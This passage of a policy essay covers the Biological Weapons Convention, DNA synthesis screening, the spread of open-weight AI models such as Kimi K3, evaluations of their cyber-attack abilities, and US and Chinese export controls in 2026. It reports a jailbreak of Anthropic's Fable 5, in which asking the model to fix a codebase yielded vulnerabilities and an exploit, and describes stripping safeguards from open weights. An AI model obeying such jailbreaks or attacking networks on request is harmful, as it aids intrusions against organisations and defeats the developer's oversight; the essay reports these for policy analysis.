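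### The Soviet programme and the missing inspectors

The Soviet Union exploited this weakness on an enormous scale. It was among the convention's original sponsors and ratified it in 1975. In the same decade it expanded its biological weapons programme and hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

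In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the plant, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to inspect, and a complaint would have gone to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

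During the 1990s, members of the convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not reliably catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and companies' secrets. Daley also lists export controls among the disputes, and concludes that ordinary politics helped cause the talks to fail. He adds, citing the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, that the technology made the politics harder. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival would also have exposed a good deal of legitimate business.

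Members did not seriously return to verification for 21 years, until they set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention. The group is now close to its deadline. It closed its December 2025 session without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft text. Disagreement over the rest could still block the whole agreement, because the group decides by consensus and no part is binding unless members accept all of it.

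The unsettled parts of the draft include some of the oldest disputes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes how some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse a sale. Iran and Russia have objected to the draft's general direction, and in August the United States questioned its wording on "legally-binding" verification. Even if negotiators agree on a text, it would set up another group to discuss what verification might involve rather than start inspections. They have five days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

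### Screening orders for DNA

A narrower control applies where a digital sequence becomes a physical substance. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which build it from a sequence the customer sends. To screen an order, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order.

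Many of the largest suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids screen orders voluntarily, but others do not, and a buyer with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier. About 34 percent of providers are in China, so rules that covered only American suppliers would leave a large gap. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that if the United States required screening for sales to American customers, foreign suppliers might adopt it to keep that business, even without a treaty. The encryption controls also relied on American commercial strength, but software companies fought them, whereas Hopkins finds that the synthesis industry supports mandatory screening.

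ChinaTalk reports that the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era DNA screening framework in 2025 and promised a stronger replacement. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a newer policy covers federally funded science, and Congress would have to act to cover other buyers. Senators from both parties have sponsored a bill that would require federal agencies to act on screening, and the House has a narrower one. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity specialists in an open letter calling for mandatory screening.

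DNA screening is a useful but still incomplete obstacle, and its technical standard is also changing. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reports that from 13 October 2026 a federal standard will require companies to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. This matters because people may use AI to design harmful sequences with no close relative in the databases. As of 2 October, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to apply the standard.

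### Where restraint worked

Biology also provides the best-known case of scientists stopping their own work. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join segments of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause cancer in people. A small committee of scientists called for a voluntary worldwide pause on certain experiments, and university and industry laboratories observed it.

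In 1975 about 140 people, including scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume research under specific restrictions. The US government soon wrote these restrictions into its guidelines. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus, although their government was then expanding its secret weapons programme.

Given that contrast, Asilomar is good evidence that a research community can agree to be careful, but little evidence of whether a state will give up a weapon. The pause was temporary, and it dealt with accidents, which every laboratory had an interest in avoiding. Vermeer does not count recombinant DNA as a dual-use technology at that stage, and treats biological weapons separately.

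The record on biological weapons is better than one would expect from a convention with no inspectors. CBW Events, whose reports come from a long-standing observer of the negotiations, notes that these weapons have not become widespread, as many commentators had feared they would, and gives the convention much of the credit. The norm against them is older than the convention, since the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned their use in war. Armies also had practical reasons to avoid them, because many agents act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, before the convention existed, so the convention can't explain all of the restraint.

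Enforcement was more direct with edited embryos. By 2013 scientists had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a much more precise tool for changing DNA. They soon called for a pause on using it to make heritable changes to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of babies whose genomes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. His work broke Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

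Vermeer classes this as a failure of governance, because the rules did not prevent the births and other researchers knew about the work without stopping it. He is right by that standard, but governance also includes identifying and punishing offenders, which the state did, and the sentence gave other scientists a reason not to copy the offender. International agreement has been harder to reach. When scientists called for a new global moratorium in 2019, many leading colleagues thought it unnecessary. The US National Academies and the World Health Organization later set out conditions for clinical work without clearly recommending a moratorium.

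### What a file does not carry

One explanation for biology's better record is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. A newcomer may fail with a published method even if it lists every step. An experienced worker can tell when a culture looks wrong and which small change is likely to rescue it. People usually learn this skill from one another in a laboratory, so it spreads much more slowly than a text.

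The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the usual example, could not turn published science into a working biological weapon, even though it had money, scientifically trained members and several years to work. In the early 1990s it tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin, but caused no known deaths. Lack of skill was probably only part of the reason these attacks failed, since the anthrax it released was a harmless strain used for vaccines. The cult did kill more than a dozen people with the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

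Recent reports suggest that the barrier remains, though they rest on expert opinion. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, reporting on an August 2026 Washington Post article, cites experts who see a significant barrier between digital tools and real biological systems. It also reports concern that AI could make an attack easier for someone with relatively little experience. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, describes "plenty of hurdles" but quotes an expert who expects the situation to become much riskier within a year if nobody intervenes. An AI system that can coach a novice through failed experiments would supply some of what written instructions leave out.

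Tacit skill can't explain the whole record. The Soviet Union overcame the barrier by employing many trained people. The scientists who followed the recombinant DNA pause were the ones who knew how to do the experiments, and He Jiankui had the skill he needed. Skill keeps the number of capable people small, so norms and criminal law have to govern only a small group. The need for physical materials also helps. Vermeer observes that genetic engineering nearly always involves cell cultures, human subjects or other things that existing laws cover, and a clinic or laboratory is easier to supervise than a person with a laptop.

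A newcomer to AI would also need a good deal of tacit skill to train a frontier model, but much less to run a finished one from its weights. Someone who has a DNA sequence, by contrast, still has to build what it specifies. In this respect AI is closer to encryption software, which people could use even if they could never have written it.

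## Copying and the release of open weights

How far a frontier model's abilities spread depends first on how they leave the company that made it. The company can publish the model's weights, someone can steal them, or a rival can copy some of the abilities by distillation.

### Publication, theft and distillation

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone access to an exact copy. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, describes the consequences in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The provider of a hosted model can monitor how customers use it, ban some of them, repair safeguards that people have bypassed, and withdraw the model. These measures require control over access, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights. People can then download the file, share it, run it on private machines that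 nobody monitors, and remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

To recall the model, the developer would have to find and delete every copy, and nobody keeps a list of them. The developer can take down its download page or publish a safer version, but copies already downloaded still work.

Some users want open weights because, as UK AISI notes, an open model gives them a base that the provider can't alter or discontinue. Customers of hosted models have no such assurance. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning in June 2026, when a US export order led the AI company Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. If those users had already held a copy of the weights, nobody could have taken it back.

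Theft also produces an exact copy, though at first only the thief has it. A spy agency that steals weights has good reason to keep them secret, but a criminal might sell them. The developer may not learn of the theft until someone uses the copy, and perhaps not even then.

In distillation, a rival trains its own model on a hosted model's answers without obtaining the weights, so the result is only an approximation. The rival still needs a reasonably good model to start from and the compute to train it, and it can learn only what the answers reveal. A provider can limit how much each customer asks, but a rival can spread its questions over many accounts, and most of the questions will look like ordinary work.

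A ban on publishing weights would not stop theft or distillation. Developers have to prevent theft by securing their computers, and distillation by monitoring how customers use their models.

### Copying and running Kimi K3

Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, shows how easy copying is. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026, and the launch post, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), promised the weights by 27 July. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) records their release that day on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company also published a detailed technical report and three of the tools behind the model's training, so other developers got some of the know-how as well as the weights.

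Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes at 8 bits per byte. A connection carrying 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would copy them in 11,200 seconds, or just over three hours.

The actual file is a little bigger, at 1.56 terabytes. Runpod, a company that rents out AI chips, explains that Moonshot stored most of the model at 4 bits per parameter but some components at 16, for an average of about 4.5. Copying the file takes about three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, or a day and a half over a home connection a tenth as fast. The file fits on a 2-terabyte disk.

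The 4-bit file is the full model rather than a cut-down edition. Developers often shrink a finished model by rounding its numbers, which can make it less accurate. According to the model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot rounded the numbers during the later stages of training, so the model learned to work with the rounded values. Runpod says no 16-bit version exists.

The size does give some protection against theft. If a developer let the computers that hold its weights send out only 10 megabits per second, a thief would need about two weeks to copy a file this big over the network, and the developer would have that long to notice. The limit wouldn't stop someone who could carry the weights out on a disk.

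Running the model takes much more equipment than storing it. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 components called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model selects 16 of them, so it uses only 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4 percent. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the next token may need different experts, so the chips must keep the whole model in fast memory.

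According to Runpod, a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory and can't load Kimi K3. Eight of the newer B200 chips, with 1,536 gigabytes, fall just short, while eight B300s are enough. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes running the model on two servers with eight H200 chips each. These are minimum configurations, and for efficient service Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips, which would fill at least eight such servers.

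Storing a model and using it at scale therefore pose different problems for a regulator. Almost anyone can store a copy of Kimi K3. Running one copy takes at least one very expensive server, which most households can't afford but companies, universities, governments and well-funded criminals can. One such server may be enough to search a single network for weaknesses. Serving millions of people, or running thousands of automated attackers at once, takes a data centre, which is far harder to hide than a disk containing the weights.

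People can also rent access to the model. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven companies offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Most charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Like internet intermediaries, these companies can keep records and turn customers away. But a customer refused by one company can try the other six, or rent chips and run a private copy.

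Moonshot has kept some legal control over large hosting businesses. Its licence requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million in any 12 months. A cloud company will probably comply, but the term has little effect on someone running a copy in secret, because Moonshot has no way to find them.

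### How far open models trail closed ones

Free copying would matter less if downloadable models were years behind the best hosted ones. The measured gap is a matter of months, but its size depends on who measures it and what they count.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) in a single index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5. The scores behind these averages are rough. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, a predecessor of K3, a score of 151.6, with a margin of error from about 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap. The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*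 lists a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

UK AISI measures only cyber ability. It looks for earlier closed models that perform about as well as an open one, then counts the months between their releases. In one set of tests, each model gets five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI also has the models attack simulated company networks, which requires a long series of connected steps. In these attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. These results give the headline lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

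That range makes the other open model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, look better than it is. It was five months behind on the separate tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best of its time. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

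The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests a wider range of abilities and finds a longer lag. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. Its overall performance was similar to GPT-5's.

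CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school examinations, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of the five subjects. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds half the time.

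By DeepSeek's own figures, the same model is only about two months behind. The estimates differ because they use different tests. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 on a public set of hard science questions, but they scored 44 and 78 on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and they choose which results to advertise. CAISI's figure is more credible because it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, but the figure compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones.

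CAISI has also tested GLM-5.2. A secondary summary by Tabbit (2026) reports that CAISI found the model's overall ability comparable to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That would put GLM-5.2 about six months behind.

| Source of the estimate | Open-weight models | Abilities counted | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
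| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, with some private tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI, according to Tabbit | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| DeepSeek, according to CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |

All of these count from the date a closed model became available to customers. Companies finish and test their models before then, so open models are somewhat further behind the best existing model than behind the best one on sale.

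### What Kimi K3 could do in tests

Kimi K3 is the most closely examined case of a powerful model whose use no one would be able to control once its weights were released. British and American evaluators tested it together while Moonshot was still its only host, and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before anyone could download the weights.

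One of their two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The lowest steps include crashing the program, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 percent, but never achieved arbitrary code execution. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

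The other test was "The Last Ones", one of the simulated networks that UK AISI had used on earlier open models. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

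Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack once. Four closed models had already done this, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's single success that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones because nobody defends it, no alarm stops a careless intruder, and its builders made sure the attack could be completed.

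The evaluators ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' usual customer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards stayed on, but it still attempted attacks. The gap between what the public can get from Kimi K3 and from a hosted American model is therefore narrower than the wide gap in ability.

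CAISI had a similar result with GLM-5.2. Its safeguards also allowed help with developing attacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of American models did. GLM-5.2 seemed better than other Chinese open models at resisting attempts to trick it, but this resistance is mainly useful when a company hosts the model for others.

A report in The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at building attacks. This is plausible because a hosted model that refuses to write attacks gives a rival few examples to learn from. If it's right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. But the assessment did not examine how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, and a developer that wants those skills can train for them directly.

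Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, conclude from the assessment that a few closed models are no longer the only ones able to break into weakly defended networks without human help. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. That is weak evidence of how reliably it can do this, but it shows that an open model can, and an attacker who fails can try again.

### Months to prepare

The premise that AI can be copied holds up well for open weights. How much harm follows depends partly on what people do during the lag between the best closed models and open models with similar abilities. UK AISI calls this lag "preparation time", because organisations with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix their own weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

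The period before open models catch up may already be ending for one large advance. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. If the lag is four to seven months, open models will match them between August and November. UK AISI cautions that it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat these jumps, and Kimi K3 had not done so by July.

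Z.ai may have come closer. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The headline of Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) puts the model nearly level with American ones. But Z.ai published the scores itself, and CAISI's experience with DeepSeek is a good reason to wait for independent tests.

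A few extra months help some defenders more than others. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI-run attacks have so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. Organisations that have ignored these for years probably won't fix them in that time. Woodward and Rogoyski also suspect that frontier models are finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. But defenders can use open models too. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face did so in July 2026 while fighting off an attack by OpenAI's models.

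These months give people time to prepare for an open model, but they don't prevent its release. Software can be patched, but the same delay would be worth much less against a danger with no quick repair, such as help with making a biological weapon. UK AISI also warns against assuming that the lag it measured for cyber ability applies to other abilities.

### One defector suffices

Anyone who wants to prevent the spread of a dangerous model has to act before it is published. The comparison with encryption makes this look harder than it is, because Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP by himself, whereas the best open-weight models come from a few well-funded companies. One of them, Moonshot AI, claims that the largest open model available was its own in nine of the past twelve months. Any of these companies could decide to stop publishing its models.

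Some companies that release open weights already withhold the weights of some models. Meta pioneered open release, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's servers. It lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way, though Alibaba has published the weights of other models. OpenAI, best known for hosted models, published the weights of a smaller one in August 2025. These companies evidently decide model by model, and may decide differently as models become more dangerous or more profitable.

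The two-week delay of GLM-5.3 is another, modest example of this discretion. Z.ai had selected security partners test the model during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic instead use a lasting restriction, requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacks.

Governments can also influence the decision to publish weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Before publication, officials can apply a rule to the company, but afterward they have to apply it to everyone who has the file.

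The pessimist replies that restraint works only if it is unanimous. If ten companies can make a model of a given ability and nine keep theirs private, the tenth can still release its own to the whole world. Unanimity becomes less likely as more companies become able to make such a model. If each of the ten is 90 percent likely to hold back and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With twenty companies it is about 12 percent. Falling training costs would keep increasing the number of companies.

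Events in the summer of 2026 fit this argument quite well. If Moonshot had withheld the weights of Kimi K3, the public would have had to rely on GLM-5.2 for only about a month, until Z.ai's planned release of GLM-5.3 at the end of August.

The assumption that companies decide independently is the weakest part of the calculation. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are all Chinese, so one government could restrain all four at once, and the chance that every company holds back would then depend mostly on that government's policy. But if Beijing decided that open release served its interests, persuading any one company to hold back would achieve little.

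The defector also needs a model worth publishing. Ten companies may be able to match last year's frontier, while only two or three come close to today's. If those two or three stopped publishing, others could still publish, but their models would lag the frontier by perhaps a year or more instead of months. The argument is therefore strong against any plan to keep a given level of ability private permanently, but much weaker against a plan to delay its release.

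A halt to open-weight releases can limit how capable the next public model is, but it can't undo earlier releases. If every developer stopped tomorrow, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro would stay in circulation, and the people who hold them could keep modifying them. Theft and distillation would also continue.

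## Government controls on AI models, 2025 to 2026

The United States first put model weights under export control in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, required an export licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, under a new category numbered 4E091. The rule also sorted countries into three tiers, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, countries under arms embargoes faced near-total restriction, and the rest had caps on the computing power they could import.

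The rule exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left the controls covering only a narrow class of models. The exemption has some logic, because a licence is meant to stop a file from leaving the country, and a file that anyone can download is already available abroad. But it also let a company avoid the licence by publishing its model's weights, though few companies would give their most expensive product away to everyone, including rivals. Just Security suggests that politics also played a part, because Senate Bill 1047, a California safety bill that covered open models, had met an intense backlash before the governor vetoed it.

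The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. The rule therefore provides no evidence about whether companies would have complied or foreigners would have evaded it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the rule, remained in force, and the Commerce Department used it against a model thirteen months later.

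### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department saying that it now needed a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere. Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. It lets the department require one company to get a licence for a particular item without first writing a general rule. American export law can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The order therefore covered foreign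 nationals living in the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) points out that these included some of the company's own employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski said no government had previously enforced export controls against access to a running model. Foreigners' remote use of American software services had not generally counted as an export.

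The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

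### Disputed accounts of the trigger

Anthropic said on 12 June that the letter contained no details of the security concern. The company believed someone had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

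Anthropic gave a fuller and slightly less dismissive account on 30 June. Amazon researchers had reported the technique after using it to make Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities. The model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and that all eight it tried could produce the exploit demonstration.

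Other accounts suggest a greater danger. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise reports of a bypass that exposed unrestricted cyber abilities, such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter, which Reuters obtained, cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models.

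These accounts overlap, since officials could have learned of a minor bypass and worried about what a foreign intelligence service might do with a better one. They differ mainly on how much the bypass had already exposed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing this down, but it made a specific claim, naming the models it said had matched Fable 5's results. One was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI's open-weight series. If Anthropic's tests were sound, a foreign intelligence service could have got the results in the Amazon report from a Chinese model despite the order.

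### A model released the next day

On 13 June Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute it with almost no conditions. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this "the market's reply" to the order. Z.ai advertised the model as one that any company anywhere could download and run on its own hardware. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a leading Japanese AI company, advertised a model offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

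Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was coincidence. That's plausible for the advertising but not for the models. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 a.m. Beijing time on 13 June, and nobody trains and tests a model like GLM-5.2 in a day, so Z.ai must have had it nearly ready. At most, the order influenced when Z.ai released the model and what the company said about it.

The coincidence still allows an unusually clear comparison between the two kinds of model. The Commerce Department made Fable 5 unavailable everywhere with one letter, because every user reached it through servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. A similar letter could not have recalled GLM-5.2. American cloud companies might have stopped offering the model if the department had told them to, but people abroad who had already saved the file could have kept using it.

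### Two readings of the reversal

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the June order shows why denying other countries access to AI fails. Hundreds of millions of people depended on the service, and when it suddenly disappeared, foreign governments and businesses learned that relying on American AI is a risk. They think the loss of trust will be hard to repair. The order also hurt the companies it was supposed to keep ahead. According to figures they cite, foreign-born people make up as much as 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories, so a ban on foreigners keeps many engineers from using their own laboratory's best model.

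Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Global Positioning System (GPS) as a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000, and afterward kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to push Europe and China to build their own systems and Russia to revive one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. If AI follows the same pattern, each time a government cuts off access to a model, other countries will have more reason to find one that can't be cut off.

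The other reading is that the order worked and the government lifted it after getting concessions. Within eighteen days Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for official tests. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners after a request from the US government, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

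Both readings fit the dates, since the concessions and the complaints came in the same eighteen days. The second is better supported on the narrow question of control. A company with an enormous user base obeyed within hours and changed its product before the restrictions ended, whereas under the encryption controls, companies and users spent years getting around the rules before the government gave up. The evidence that the order drove customers to open models is weaker. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Chinese open-weight models now account for about 61 percent of the traffic among the top models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. But they date the rise from late 2024, long before the order, and OpenRouter's customers have already chosen a service that makes switching easy.

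Eighteen days is also too short to show whether the United States could deny a hosted model to foreigners for a year. In a year, Anthropic could have built nationality checks, which determined foreigners could then have evaded with borrowed or stolen accounts.

### China's draft controls

China also began to consider controls that summer. On 7 July Reuters reported that Beijing might restrict exports of Chinese models, a move that FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compares to the American order. The Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss overseas access to their best models. The strictest option was to bar public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). People had been predicting a Chinese clampdown on open models since early 2025, but Webster's *Will China Crack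 Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) noted in August that the releases had continued.

On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI items that China would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026). The proposed bans include software that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China classes as "core data".

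The most important item for open weights is the one on the core technology of large models, which includes weights, source code and training methods. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model needs to meet only one of three tests to be covered:

- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the same figure as in the American rule.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
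- It is at a "global leading level", which means ranking in the world's top ten on overall performance, usage, safety or some other measure.

As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have passed the first test. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Four passed the second, including Kimi K3. There are two tests because Chinese companies build models that use only some of their parameters at a time. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per active parameter for each token of training data. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would take about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A model that used all 2.8 trillion of its parameters at once would reach it with about 6 trillion tokens. A rule based only on compute can therefore miss a very large model, but a company can avoid a rule based on parameters by building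 a model just under the limit.

The third test gives officials the most discretion. It doesn't specify whose ranking to use, and rankings often disagree, so a ministry that wanted to cover a particular model could probably find a ranking that would include it.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes access through application programming interfaces, which let customers' software use a model hosted on its provider's servers. Installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, although a Chinese company using its own overseas servers might get an automatic licence. The draft is nearly the reverse of the American order, which cut off foreigners' use of a hosted model.

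| Measure | Weights not yet public | Use of a hosted model from abroad | Weights already public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US diffusion rule | Controlled if training exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered | Exempt | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
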